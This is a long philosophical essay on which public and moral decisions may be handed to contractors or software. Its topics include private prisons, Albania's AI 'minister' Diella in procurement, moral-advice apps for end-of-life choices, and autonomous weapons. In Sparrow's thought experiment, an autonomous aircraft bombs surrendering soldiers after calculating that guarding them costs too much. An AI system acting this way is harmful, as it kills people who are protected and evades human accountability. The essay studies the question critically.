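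But a company could promise in its contract to follow every instruction. In earlier work, Dorfman and Harel replied that a contract sets terms in advance and leaves the company to pursue its own ends within them, whereas officials belong to a practice that elected politicians can steer continually. This seems to make the distinction a matter of degree, because a contract could let a minister intervene every day, and some public agencies are largely independent of ministers.

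### Can software defer to the state?

A program that calculates release dates applies the same rule every time and has no feelings about anyone's crime. If deference only means that the result matches the state's instructions, the program meets the condition better than any guard. But deferring usually means setting aside a view of one's own, which a program cannot do because it has none.

The release-date program doesn't defer to anyone, but that alone doesn't show that it has taken over punishment from the state. A cell lock doesn't defer to anyone either, and nobody thinks it has taken over punishment, because the officer who turns the key is the one who acts. Likewise, an official is the one who acts when the program is used, as long as the legislature has settled the rule and the official is using the program to apply it.

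The difficulty arises when the state's instructions don't settle a case. Suppose the disciplinary code allows isolation for "serious disruption", and a model trained on old incident reports determines what is serious. The state has not made that judgement, so the result depends on which reports the developer selected and on how guards behaved years ago. An official who is unsure can ask a superior, who can ask the minister. Engineers could build a system that stops and refers such cases to an official. This would meet much of Dorfman and Harel's concern, but only because the official would then be making the decision.

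Their ideal official is also hard to reconcile with the dignity arguments for a human judge, which call for someone who thinks the case through and takes personal responsibility for the result. A judge can meet both standards up to a point, since the law requires her to use discretion. A prison officer with strong, independent moral views might be admirable by one standard and dangerous by the other. Teaching people not to hand off their decisions therefore also requires teaching them which decisions are theirs to make.

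### The gaps that contractors fill

The political philosopher Chiara Cordelli bases her case in *The Privatized State* (2020) largely on discretion. No statute or contract can settle everything, so whoever carries out a public programme also makes some of its policy. A company that trains unemployed people, for instance, has to decide what counts as a good excuse for missing a class, and someone may lose money as a result. Cordelli draws on Kant to argue that private parties have no right to settle their fellow citizens' rights and duties by their own judgement, however good that judgement is. On this view, a large part of the reason for having a state is to free people from being subject to one another's private judgement. A government cannot make such decisions legitimate by signing a contract, because it holds its authority on the public's behalf and may not give away what makes that authority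 legitimate.

This argument would also apply outside prisons, for example to a software company whose engineers choose the score at which a benefit claim counts as suspicious, if no public body has set that score.

The philosopher Joseph Heath thinks that critics of privatisation have generalised from alarming cases. *Public Provision in Democratic Societies* (O’Neill, 2023) reports his view in detail before criticising it. Prisons, border security and military contractors have dominated the debate, but "privatisation" also covers a town that hires a firm to collect rubbish, which changes who provides a service, and a public service that starts to charge its users, which changes who pays. The state both provides and pays for services less often than people assume, since many countries provide near-universal health care through regulated insurance and private providers. Heath sees state provision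 as a remedy for market failure, which governments should use when it improves efficiency.

His point about variety defeats any argument for banning privatisation as such. It does little to weaken Dorfman and Harel's position, since they claim only that some goods are inherently public. It is a bigger problem for Cordelli, because every contractor uses some discretion, even the bin lorry driver who decides whether a bag left beside the bin counts as rubbish. She needs to explain how much discretion is too much.

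O'Neill agrees that some privatisation is harmless and that a conclusion about prisons may not carry over to other services. But he objects that Heath counts only efficiency. He imagines a parent who tries to treat four children equally by giving each a set of vouchers to spend on the parent's time, money and attention. The scheme might be equal and even efficient, but it is a strange way to show equal love. Public services can likewise express that citizens are equals, and O'Neill's favourite example is the public library. He thinks governments often have good reason to bring contracted-out work back in-house.

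O'Neill's reasons must be weighed against cost and quality, and don't amount to a prohibition. The case for an outright ban is therefore strongest for coercion. For other work, the presumption in favour of public officials is weaker, but it grows stronger as the work involves more discretion over other people's rights.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed a piece of software called Diella to his cabinet. Diella had been a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the government's website for public services, since January. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) developed it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026). Rama put Diella in charge of public procurement, the government's purchasing of goods, services and building work, and promised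 tenders "100 percent free from corruption".

The legal basis is much more ordinary than the title. Article 3 of President Bajram Begaj's decree appointing Rama as prime minister made Rama directly responsible for Diella, as Tirana Times reported. Kosovo 2.0's *Diella* (2025) describes the decree as authorising him to create a virtual ministry. Rama used his own speaking time to present a speech by Diella to parliament, on the ground that the decree had placed Diella among his responsibilities, according to Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly*. Critics had called the appointment unconstitutional, and the speech replied that office is a matter of duty and not of flesh and blood, as Periskopi's *Diella talks in the vault* reported. That reply is weak because a duty of office requires someone whom parliament can blame for failing in it.

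There is little sign that Diella has decided any tender. The IT expert Besmir Semanaj told DW that there was no public evidence of an autonomous decision-maker. A commentator in Kosovo Online's *Avatar modeled after an actress becomes part of the Albanian cabinet* said that officials make and sign the final procurement decisions, and worried that people could manipulate the system through the documents they enter. In August 2026, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* still described the evaluation of tenders as a future task. It also reported that prosecutors accuse senior officials at AKSHI, the agency in charge of Diella, of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks.

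A month later, ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026), a report from the Spanish news agency EFE, mentioned a challenge in the Constitutional Court and stated that no named person was legally responsible for Diella's decisions. That statement seems to contradict Article 3, but both could be right if Rama is politically responsible for the whole system and nobody in particular is responsible for a given contract. That would not help a losing bidder much, because a prime minister can hardly explain why one bid to resurface a road scored 71 points and another 68.

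Rama now endorses a version of non-delegability. On 25 September 2026 he told the UN General Assembly that no machine carries democratic legitimacy and no algorithm inherits constitutional responsibility. He said that every decision affecting the public must still have behind it a legal mandate, a human institution and a named person who can be called to answer. Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reported the speech.

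On 17 November 2026 Rama's government presented a new model of centralised procurement. According to a government transcript, the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* (2026), Rama said the government was ready to start building the new electronic system. Diella would compile a file on each business from more than 40 public registers, so that bidders no longer had to collect paperwork. It would also supervise the drafting of technical specifications, the calculation of price limits, and the examination and evaluation of bids. According to the agency's summary, humans will still make the decisions. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports that Rama also announced a second system, Gjoni, for particular procurement processes, and promised that anyone with concerns could check the process manually.

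By late 2026 Albania had given software called Diella the title of minister, while officials apparently kept the decisions. The planned system could shift those decisions to the software even if an official still signs every contract. A technical specification can determine who wins a tender before anyone bids, for example by describing a water pump that only one firm makes. If Diella drafts the specification and scores the bids, and an official simply signs off on the highest-scoring one, the official has decided very little.

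Procurement is also a harder case for the philosophers than prisons are. Buying printers is not a form of punishment, so Dorfman and Harel's argument hardly applies. Cordelli's applies better, since somebody has to decide how much weight to give quality when spending public money. But a town council could vote on that weight and let a program do the calculations, and her argument would give no obvious reason to object.

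### The Non-Delegable Core

Rama's position at the UN resembles the "Non-Delegable Core", an idea that Zeynep Engin and David Hand set out in 2025. Engin and colleagues develop it in their paper on digital statecraft, by which they mean governing digital systems well and governing well with them. The four kinds of decision in the core involve fundamental rights, coercive power, irreversible consequences and moral judgement that no one could specify beforehand. Engin and colleagues derive the need for a human decision-maker from a set of conditions that make authority legitimate:

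- **Accountability:** a person or a human institution can face consequences for the decision.
- **Traceable authority:** an unbroken chain of authorisation connects the decision to the people in whose name someone makes it.
- **Consent:** the people subject to the arrangements can understand and shape them.
- **Revisability:** people can contest a decision and reach a human authority that can correct it.

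They add that those in power must exercise judgement over time, as trustees for people who will live with the consequences, including people not yet born.

Traceability requires a chain of authority that leads to the right public body. Scotland and Wales run their own health services, for example, while the UK Parliament controls data protection and medical device regulation. An AI system in a Scottish hospital may therefore be authorised by a level of government with no mandate over the hospital. Engin and colleagues count this as a failure of legitimacy even if the system works well.

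It is much less clear how the list follows from the conditions. A resident's parking permit should also come from an accountable office with traceable authority and a route of appeal. If the conditions require a human to make every decision, software can't issue parking permits. If they don't, another criterion is needed to pick out the four kinds on the list.

Coercive power has the best support, since Dorfman and Harel's argument about punishment and Cordelli's about private judgement both apply to it. Including judgement that no one could specify beforehand also follows fairly directly from the democratic argument, because a contractor or program exercising it makes policy without authority. Irreversible consequences have some connection with revisability, since an appeal can't undo them and the check has to come earlier. But this is a reason to use the most reliable check available, which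 might be another machine. On fundamental rights, Engin and colleagues rely on existing constitutional and human rights traditions, and single out rights whose violation no later remedy can adequately repair, which largely repeats the point about irreversibility. About half of the list therefore follows from the democratic argument, and the rest depends on how much is at stake.

Another gap is that the core, read literally, would permit the Israeli private prison. The company's guards would have been human and present, their employer could have dismissed them, and a chain of authorisation would have run from the voters through the Knesset and the contract to the guards. To exclude the prison, Engin and colleagues would have to show that a contract with a company breaks this chain, as Cordelli tries to do.

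They also recognise that individually minor decisions can add up to harm. Their main example is content moderation, where removing one post rarely matters much but millions of removals can narrow what a society can discuss. For these cases they ask for an institution that monitors the overall pattern and has the power to correct it, rather than a person in each decision. They limit this second level to effects on public knowledge and democracy, but the same approach would suit procurement. A single printer contract hardly affects fundamental rights, but a parliament should find out if a system steadily steers contracts to the same few firms. A body that looked for such patterns would probably protect Albanians better than having a person sign off every award, particularly because, as Engin and colleagues point out, the better a system performs, the harder people find it to second-guess.

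### Asking an office-holder for an answer

Engin and colleagues' condition of consent requires something of citizens as well as governments. They write that people who lack the practical ability to understand and influence the arrangements they live under only appear to consent. To see what that ability involves, suppose a town gives its school-meals contract to a new caterer after software has ranked the bids, and the food gets worse.

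A parent who wants an answer first has to find out who held the legal power to award the contract. This may not be the person who announced it, and it isn't the company that wrote the software. In Albania, the parent would have to go beyond the minister's title and read Article 3, then find the official who signed.

The parent also has to ask why price counted for 70 points and quality for 30, and who chose those numbers. An explanation of how the program ranks bids can help find mistakes, but it doesn't justify the ranking. If the official replies that the system produced the ranking, the parent should be able to recognise that this doesn't answer the question. If the official refuses to say more, the parent needs to know who can insist on an answer, perhaps a review board, a court, an auditor or a local councillor. Parents will notice some problems only by comparing notes with people in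 other towns.

None of this requires programming, and a teacher could build a class around it. Students could take the published documents of a real tender, follow it from the specification to the signature, and mark each point where somebody made a trade-off. They could then write to the office with a question that a particular person would have to answer. The exercise depends on records that name the people who made those trade-offs. Rama's promise of manual checks would help with the records, but if nobody's name is on the specification, a losing bidder could check every page and still not know whom to ask.

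## A family's end-of-life decision and the limits of moral advice

When a patient is unconscious and has left no instructions, a relative may have to decide whether to continue treatment. The relative holds no public office, so arguments about democratic authority don't explain why he shouldn't hand the decision to software. If there is a reason, it has to come from the nature of moral judgement or from his relationship with the patient.

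The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, imagines a man called Adam whose father, Zack, is in a coma after a car accident. Zack, a utilitarian philosopher, has spent much of his career arguing that people should do what is best for the greatest number, but in his own life he has often put those close to him first. If Adam tells the doctors to stop treatment, Zack will most likely die, and his organs could save three people. If they do everything they can, he will most likely live another ten years with a reduced quality of life. Adam is an only child, he loves his father, and he doesn't know what to do. A friend tells him about a phone app trained on ethics journals and interviews with professional ethicists. It very accurately reproduces the advice a panel of ethicists would give. Adam enters the details, does what the app recommends, and sleeps well that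 night.

Sparrow thinks Adam is foolish, because his thinking is shallow about something that calls for depth. Adam hasn't escaped the decision, either. If he later comes to believe that the recommendation was wrong, he will feel remorse for what he himself did, and having used the best advice available won't console him.

Sparrow compares Adam with two men whose problems aren't moral. Brian struggles with compound interest and uses an app to work out what a mortgage will cost him. Charles's car makes a funny noise, and he does what a reliable garage recommends without thinking further. Nobody would call either of them shallow, and they would be foolish to ignore the advice. If it is wrong, they can tell themselves that they acted sensibly on what they knew. The same is presumably true of someone who asks a program how an investment is likely to perform, or a doctor who uses a diagnostic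 tool to read a scan. Such decisions can also have a moral side. If Brian were risking his children's home, the app could still do the arithmetic, but he would have to decide whether the risk was fair to them.

### Advice from someone who has been there

Sparrow takes his explanation from the Australian philosopher Raimond Gaita, who wrote about "the personal in ethics". On this view, moral questions have right and wrong answers, and Adam can't make his choice right just by approving of it. Any competent person could take over Brian's calculation without changing it, but nobody can answer Adam's question for him, because he is asking what he should do as this man's son. How he answers also shows his character. Tiredness can cause a mistake in arithmetic, but Gaita thinks that being sentimental about Zack would itself be a way of getting the moral question wrong, not merely a cause of the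 mistake.

Adam can still ask for advice, and doing so can show that he takes the decision seriously. The doctors can tell him how well his father is likely to live, and anyone who has studied ethics can explain how a utilitarian would weigh the three other patients. But Sparrow thinks the most valuable advice comes from someone who has faced a similar decision. Following Gaita, he says that some people have something to say on a subject while others using the same words do not, and that listeners judge this from the speaker's life and manner. A remark can be profound when an admirable person makes it but banal when printed on a tea towel. An app has no life to give its words weight, so Sparrow concludes that it can be neither wise nor foolish, and that at most it can help Adam in the way a book can.

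The point about responsibility is convincing, but it applies to human advisers too, because Adam would be just as responsible if he had followed a friend's advice. Only the point about authority separates people from machines, and the comparison with a book complicates it. A memoir by a woman who agreed to switch off her father's ventilator draws on her own experience, and readers can take it seriously without ever seeing her face. If an app found the right passage and showed it to Adam, he would get some of what she could have told him in person. Sparrow's argument is therefore strongest against an app that gives its own verdict, as Adam's does.

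### The puzzle about moral experts

Philosophers call what Adam does moral deference, which means accepting a moral conclusion because someone or something else says so, without grasping the reasons. Paulina Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, quotes a puzzle that Sarah McGrath raised in 2011. If there are moral facts, and some are deep and hard to see, then some people should be better than others at discovering them. Deferring to these experts should seem no more peculiar than deferring to a scientist or a geographer. Yet it does seem peculiar, or, in McGrath's word, "off-putting".

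McGrath presented this as a difficulty for moral realists, who believe that moral facts exist independently of what anyone thinks. But most of their opponents also want to say that people can be mistaken about morality and can learn from one another, so they too have to explain why Adam shouldn't learn the answer from an expert.

Perhaps deferring to moral advice is troubling because nobody can tell who the experts are. Charles can check the mechanic's advice by starting the car, but Adam has no such test. His app is accurate only at predicting what ethicists would say, which is little help if they are mistaken. In *Moral Testimony*, a survey of the debate, Alison Hills (2013) doubts that this is the full explanation. Adam only needs someone with the experience and judgement to be right about this question, not every moral question. And if moral judgements are generally unreliable, so are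 his own. People who refuse to defer may doubt the adviser, but they also think it important to work the question out for themselves.

### Understanding the reasons

Hills explains this through moral understanding, which she defines as a set of abilities. Suppose that Adam ought to continue the treatment, and that the reason is that Zack would value the years he has left and nobody has a claim on his organs while he can recover. To understand why he ought to continue, Adam has to believe both the conclusion and the reason. He also has to be able, in the right circumstances, to do six things:

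- follow someone else's explanation of why he ought to continue;
- explain it in his own words;
- draw the conclusion when he has only the reason;
- draw the right conclusion in a similar case where the reasons differ, for instance if Zack would never wake up;
- give the right reason when he has only the conclusion;
- give the right reason for the conclusion in the similar case.

People learn these abilities by practising, as they learn to swim, and usually can't learn them just by being told. Hills thinks they are worth having because they help people get later decisions right and let them do the right thing for the right reasons, which philosophers call morally worthy action. Kant compared a shopkeeper who gives correct change out of duty with one who does it out of self-interest. Hills adds a third, who gives correct change only because someone told him it was right. His motives may be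 good, but he didn't act on the reasons that make the action right.

Suppose Adam instead calls a friend who once had to make this decision about her mother. She tells him to continue the treatment, he trusts her, and she is right. In Hills's view, he does the right thing, but his action isn't morally worthy. It can be morally worthy if the friend explains her reasons and he comes to see their force for himself. The same is true of the app. Hills objects to how Adam forms his belief, whatever its source, so her account gives him no reason to prefer a friend to an equally reliable system. An app that explained its recommendation well might even help him more than a friend who didn't explain hers.

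The philosopher Julia Markovits argues that an action based on testimony can have moral worth. A patient who takes a medicine because a competent doctor recommends it has a good reason to take it, and the same could hold for moral advice. Hills replies that the doctor has expertise the patient lacks, and that Markovits can't easily identify an equivalent difference in the moral case. This dispute is mostly about how much credit Adam deserves, but for Zack it matters far more that Adam gets the decision right.

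Hills accepts much of this. In 2009 she wrote that it was unacceptable for a mature adult to refuse to think about moral questions, but in the later survey she allows that some people would do better to find a good adviser and do as they are told. She compares them with people who can't stop at one glass of wine and so shouldn't copy someone who can. *testimony and moral understanding* (2013), a post on a philosophy blog, adds that even if testimony gives people knowledge without understanding, they wouldn't necessarily understand more by ignoring it. Adam could follow his friend's advice today and spend the next month working out why it was right, though he would still have acted before he understood.

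### When taking advice is sensible

According to Sreenivasen (2023), even defenders of moral deference tend to accept that there is some objection to overcome. Sliwa seems to be an exception, since she argues that relying on moral testimony is no worse than relying on any other kind. In her everyday examples, a couple asks a friend whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents for more money towards the wedding, and a journalist asks a friend whether dodging her family's questions about a dangerous trip would amount to lying. Nobody finds it disturbing that they seek this advice.

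Sliwa argues that people may ask for moral advice because they suspect that self-interest is distorting their judgement, or because they know that a friend is better at recognising unfairness, for example. She compares this skill to reading X-rays, which people get better at as they see more images. Someone who worries about bias may even do worse by thinking further after hearing the advice, because that gives them another chance to talk themselves out of it.

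She then reexamines the cases that make deference seem wrong. A man sees a child drowning and calls a friend to ask whether he should ruin his new suit to save her. It is disturbing that he has to ask. A woman decides that eating meat is wrong because one friend says so, but one friend's word is poor evidence on a question that divides thoughtful people. Susan always asks her mother what to do, and blames her when it goes badly. Susan is trying to get someone else to make the decision rather than asking for advice.

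Adam has an excellent reason to ask for advice, because he can't bear to see his father die and may give too little weight to the three strangers. But thoughtful people would disagree about his case, and an app that gives a single recommendation may hide how divided the ethicists are. He also resembles Susan, since he wants to believe that the app made the decision. Sliwa can therefore criticise him without objecting to moral deference itself. This diagnosis seems better than Sparrow's because it would allow Adam to use the same app to check his bias, look for the strongest case against its recommendation, and then decide.

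Sliwa also limits her defence of advice. She distinguishes relying on other people for a belief from using them to make one's decisions, and she objects to the latter even when the question isn't a moral one. On this view, Adam may learn from his friend but still has to make the decision himself.

### Would the same argument rule out friends?

Jesús Torrecilla Pinero makes a stronger claim in a preprint on AI governance. He argues that moral judgement is "constitutively personal", meaning that part of what makes something a moral judgement is that a person makes it. He starts from five axioms, including the distinction between persons and things and the idea, dating back to Aristotle, that nothing can replace practical wisdom. Algorithms may help people deliberate, but he thinks that when people delegate the judgement itself, nobody is judging. His examples are risk scores in criminal justice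 and AI systems that steer healthcare coverage decisions.

The requirement that a person judge could mean that any person may do it, or that it must be the person whose decision it is. If any person will do, Adam may simply obey his friend, because she has judged. Under the stricter reading, he may not obey either her or the app. But that reading is difficult to apply in a hospital. It is Zack's life, and Adam is deciding only because Zack can't. If nobody could judge in another person's place, families could not decide for unconscious patients.

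Torrecilla Pinero's axiom about persons and things suggests the more lenient version, which gives no reason to object to a son who does whatever his friend says. Susienka's demand that someone own the decision and bear its moral weight works better here. Adam can own a decision that he makes on his father's behalf or reaches with a friend's help, but not one where he merely passes on a verdict from the friend or the app.

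### Advisors that ask questions

Supporters of artificial moral advisors, AI systems meant to make their users morally better, start from the fact that people often decide badly without help. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, note that people miss relevant information, follow gut reactions, and fail to do what they know to be right. Software could gather the facts, point out a user's biases and suggest considerations the user had missed. Professional Go players, for example, improved after observing how AI systems played. But Landes and colleagues share the worry about moral deskilling. Someone who follows unexplained advice may do the right thing but will be no better at deciding without the software.

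Their solution depends on a distinction between deference and what they call inspiration. If Rahij tells Sonja that it is raining and she believes him, she defers. If he points at the window and she looks, she learns it for herself. Someone who learns this way doesn't need a knowledgeable or even sincere source. In another example, Sonja is a biologist whose colleague always jokes that she has messed up the statistics in her new paper. One day the joke makes her think back over her draft, and she finds a real mistake.

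This answers Sparrow well, because moral authority matters much less if Adam can examine the suggestion himself than if he has to take somebody's word for what to do. Landes and colleagues therefore favour "Socratic" advisors, which ask the user questions instead of giving instructions. Such an app might ask Adam whether he would decide differently if nobody needed his father's organs, or what Zack did when someone he loved was ill. If Adam then remembers that Zack once spent months at his own mother's bedside, despite his theory, he has learned something relevant that no panel of ethicists could have told him.

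Questions can also steer people. An app that kept asking about the three patients on the waiting list and never about Zack would push Adam towards one answer without stating it. A Socratic advisor also depends on a user who is willing to think, and a frightened man in a hospital may just want to know what to do. Landes and colleagues accept that deference has the advantage here, because it lets people learn things they lack the patience or ability to work out.

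### What a machine would need

In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, an Oxford doctoral thesis that Hills co-supervised, Jen Semler (2025) argues that a machine would have to be capable of intentional action, respond to moral reasons and have moral understanding to be a moral agent. Intentional action requires mental states such as beliefs. Semler argues that moral agency does not require consciousness, so an AI system could qualify in principle. But she concludes that existing language models and reinforcement learning systems have no mental states and only minimal moral competence.

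Sparrow requires much more. He thinks that a moral agent must be capable of remorse, and that we could only recognise remorse in a creature with something like a human body and face. In the short essay *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers* (2023), Lina Alrawashdeh argues that a computer could store the fact that torture is wrong but could never fully grasp how serious that wrong is without having felt pain. If either is right, better software will make no difference. Semler's conclusion about present systems depends more on the evidence, and it dates from January 2025. A current language model could probably produce text that appears to show all six of Hills's abilities. But Hills also requires believing the conclusion and the reason, so if Semler is right that these systems have no mental states, producing the text isn't enough.

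Semler also argues that delegating moral decisions to AI systems is wrong even when their outputs are reliable, because it replaces what should be a moral action with mere behaviour. The argument applies most clearly to a hospital that lets software switch off ventilators. It applies less clearly to Adam, because he still instructs the doctors and can answer for that action. Even a machine that qualified as a responsible agent might be the wrong one to decide about Zack. Semler thinks that a machine without consciousness could not fill certain roles in the moral community, and being someone's son seems a plausible example.

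### Teaching without a list of answers

Sparrow writes that if moral truths worked like scientific ones, an ethics course could fit on a short handout with instructions to be honest, respect people and not harm them unnecessarily, all of which students already know. Adding the correct answer to Adam's dilemma would hardly improve the handout, because a student who has memorised "continue the treatment" may have none of the abilities on Hills's list.

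A teacher can test whether students are able to reason about the case by changing its details. For example, Zack might have refused such treatment in writing, nobody might need his organs, or Adam might stand to inherit the house. Students would have to say whether each change makes a difference and why, and those who had only learned the answer to the original case would have no basis for doing so. The teacher could also ask them to give the best reasons for a conclusion they reject, which practises the same abilities by working from a conclusion back to reasons.

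Teachers can sometimes say what they think. Sliwa points out that a trainee learning to read X-rays does well to ask an experienced supervisor about the difficult ones, and that relying on the answers can help the trainee improve. Croce (2019) notes in *Moral Understanding, Testimony, and Moral Exemplarity* that it is still disputed whether testimony can pass on moral understanding itself. A sensible compromise is for students to write down their own decision about Zack before the teacher gives hers, and then work out exactly where they disagree with her.

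Gaita's view implies that it also matters who is teaching. A nurse who has sat with many families may have something to say about Adam's decision that a lecturer in ethical theory does not. Sliwa later moved closer to this position, criticising Hills in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* for leaving out the importance of first-hand experience. A nineteen-year-old could handle every variation of the case in class and still be unprepared for the intensive care unit.

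Non-delegability is itself a moral claim, so teaching it raises the same problem. A student who avoids advice apps only because her lecturer told her to has deferred on a moral question. She may refuse an app that would have helped her think, and later approve a trusted colleague's decision without examining it.

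## Lethal force and the loss of moral skill

Soldiers also decide about life and death, often within seconds and about strangers who may be trying to kill them. Armies are now building machines that take over part of that decision. Once switched on, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without anyone approving each strike. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the person who switched it on may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. Many military drones are not autonomous in this sense, because a remote pilot picks the target and fires.

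Philosophers worry that such weapons will create responsibility gaps and cause moral deskilling among soldiers.

### Who answers for a robot's war crime

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. There was no targeting error. The aircraft's software had calculated, say, that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow asks who should face it here, and argues in five steps:

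1. An army may use a weapon only if someone can fairly take the blame for the deaths it causes.
2. Blaming the programmers would be unfair, unless they were negligent.
3. Blaming the commander who sent the weapon would be unfair, because he did not control its choice of target.
4. Blaming the machine makes no sense.
5. So an army may not use the weapon.

Sparrow thinks respect for an enemy requires, at the least, that someone take responsibility for killing them. An army that kills people without this treats them "like vermin", he argues, and their families are entitled to know who was responsible and why. Responsibility also matters in practice, because courts can't prosecute war crimes without a culprit. Sparrow accepts that every war has accidents for which nobody is to blame, but he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody to blame. He thinks this is part of what is wrong with anti-personnel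 mines.

The programmers may have warned the army that the system sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case the army took on the risk. And if the system learns from experience, its designers can neither predict nor control everything it does. Sparrow compares them to the parents of grown-up children. He thinks the machine itself could be responsible only if we could punish it, and that punishment requires real suffering, the kind that would make us feel we had wronged the machine if it turned out to be innocent. A machine that could suffer like that would be a moral person, so losing it in battle would be as bad as losing a human soldier, which would defeat the purpose of building it.

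The step about the commander is the hardest to establish. Armies already hold an officer responsible when an artillery shell lands off target, because he accepted that risk when he gave the order. Sparrow agrees that the same reasoning works for the autonomous weapons of his time. He thinks it becomes unfair as weapons become more autonomous, because the commander's orders then influence what the weapon does without determining it. He compares these weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that the adults who send them into battle don't control what they do, but too immature to take the blame.

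This comparison may help Sparrow's opponents. Someone who sends a ten-year-old into a village with a rifle is surely to blame for the civilians the child shoots, and the fact that he can't control the child makes his conduct worse. The same could be true of a commander who releases a weapon he can't control. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a later article in the same journal, rejects Sparrow's argument altogether and argues that autonomous weapons are not morally problematic in principle.

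An army could avoid the problem by having a person approve every strike. Sparrow thinks this would work for a while. But enemies can jam the radio link, and air combat is becoming too fast for human reactions, so an army that waits for approval may lose to one that doesn't. Even a pilot who has the final say may rely on a computer to label other aircraft as friend or foe. If the label is wrong, it is again unclear whether the pilot is to blame.

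### Accepting responsibility in advance

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for every action in a war. But they argue that a person of high enough standing could give a "blank check", accepting responsibility beforehand for whatever the machines do. The ethicist Benedikt Bussmann, who recently joined the arms manufacturer Rheinmetall, defends a related view in *KI im Krieg*, an interview with trend. He holds that whoever sends out a system knowing that they can't fully control it is responsible for the whole operation, although the system's developers have responsibilities of their own. On his view, the commander doesn't have to formally accept responsibility beforehand, because knowingly taking the risk is enough.

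Accepting responsibility in advance deals fairly well with the objection that punishing the commander is unjust. A general who understood the risks and could have refused has little to complain about if a court later punishes him. A lieutenant whose career depends on signing is less free to refuse, so it matters that Champagne and Tonkens require the person who accepts responsibility to have high standing.

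It does less for the families. Suppose a mother asks why the weapon killed her son after he had dropped his rifle. The general can explain why he sent the weapon to that valley, and he can accept punishment, but he can't give her a reason for the attack on the surrendering men because he never had one. He is much like the education authority in the swimming-lesson case, which could be liable for a lesson that somebody else ran. Sparrow thinks the mother is owed the reasons for the attack as well as the name of someone responsible.

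An artillery officer couldn't explain much more about a shell that went astray than a commander could about an autonomous weapon's strike. *Robots and Respect* (2016) makes a similar point against Sparrow's later argument that autonomous weapons fail to express respect for enemy combatants. It argues that they don't really differ in this respect from weapons armies already accept. How much the commander decided before releasing the weapon seems to matter more. If he sends it to destroy tanks in an empty desert for an hour, his reasons for the order explain nearly every strike that follows. If he sends it to find and attack fighters in a city for a week, they explain very few. Having the commander accept responsibility in advance for whatever the weapon does is therefore a good answer to Sparrow in the desert, but in the city it does little more than identify someone to punish.

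*The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Schwarz, 2026) argues that much current work on military AI neglects this moral side of responsibility. Researchers and officials concentrate on designing "responsible" systems and complying with humanitarian law, but an attack can be lawful and still be wrong. Schwarz traces the word "responsibility" to the Latin for pledging something in return. She takes it to mean a relationship in which people answer to those affected by their actions and see them as human beings instead of data points. The general's blank cheque falls short of that standard because he gives it to his own side before he knows whom the weapon will kill. Schwarz's account explains what is missing from the general's answer to the mother, although the origin of a word can't prove what officers owe their enemies.

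Schwarz also wants people to ask whether their current actions are likely to lead to a more violent future, a question that even perfect rules for assigning blame would not settle. Bussmann has a similar concern. He says people have historically found it easier to kill as killing became more abstract, though he wants more psychological research on what happens when a machine selects the target.

### What soldiers learn by deciding

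*Tools of war and virtue* (Hovd, 2023) retells a story from Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger. In 2004 Scharre's sniper team was watching Taliban routes on the Afghanistan-Pakistan border when a girl of five or six came up the trail with some goats. She was a lookout for Taliban fighters, which Scharre says made her a lawful target. When the team discussed the failed mission afterwards, nobody mentioned shooting her as an option.

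A weapon that attacked every lawful target might have killed her. The philosopher Shannon Vallor worries that, over time, soldiers who leave such encounters to machines may lose the ability to see what Scharre's team saw. *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (Vallor, 2014) adapts the idea of deskilling from sociologists who studied how automation had devalued the practical knowledge of machinists and artisans.

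Vallor's theory starts from Aristotle's view that people acquire virtues as they acquire crafts, through repeated practice. A learner needs good examples to follow, some motivation, and enough opportunities to form a habit. *Rituals and Machines* (2019), an article about her theory, adds that the learner needs appropriate feedback. A technology can therefore deskill people either by removing the practice or by hiding the results of their actions.

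An automated weapon could deprive soldiers of both practice in moral judgement and feedback on it. A soldier at a checkpoint has to work out whether a man reaching into his coat is a threat, and may have to hold fire while frightened. Afterwards he finds out whether he was right, and his comrades tell him what they thought of his decision. If a machine identifies threats and fires, he practises neither the judgement nor the restraint, and if he is also at a screen a thousand miles away, he may never learn who died.

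For Vallor, moral skill is the ability to tell what a situation calls for. Virtue also requires reliably acting on that knowledge out of concern for the good. She thinks people need the skill before they can develop virtue or practical wisdom, Aristotle's term for deliberating well about what to do. An officer who doesn't realise that the figure on her screen is a child has no reason to hesitate, however well she deliberates.

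This creates a problem for human oversight. Vallor argues that a legitimate supervisor must have more experience and practical wisdom than those she supervises, and asks what wisdom people who had never fought could offer an army of autonomous weapons. A military might keep a person in the control room for years while gradually losing everyone who could do the job well.

Vallor also thinks that technology could strengthen moral skills, which she calls upskilling, although market and cultural forces don't currently favour it. Her discussion of care robots suggests how this could happen. A robot that takes over only the most exhausting tasks could leave nurses with more energy to talk to patients and comfort them, which is how they learn to care well. A military equivalent might track routine radar contacts so that an officer has longer to examine a doubtful one.

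### When the army changes around the officer

Hovd objects that Vallor's argument works only if military virtue is a separate kind of virtue that people can learn only in war. Vallor does write that soldiers can't acquire it "in the classroom, or even in a simulator". Hovd thinks military courage is ordinary courage in a military setting, so a reasonably good person joins the military with most of what they need.

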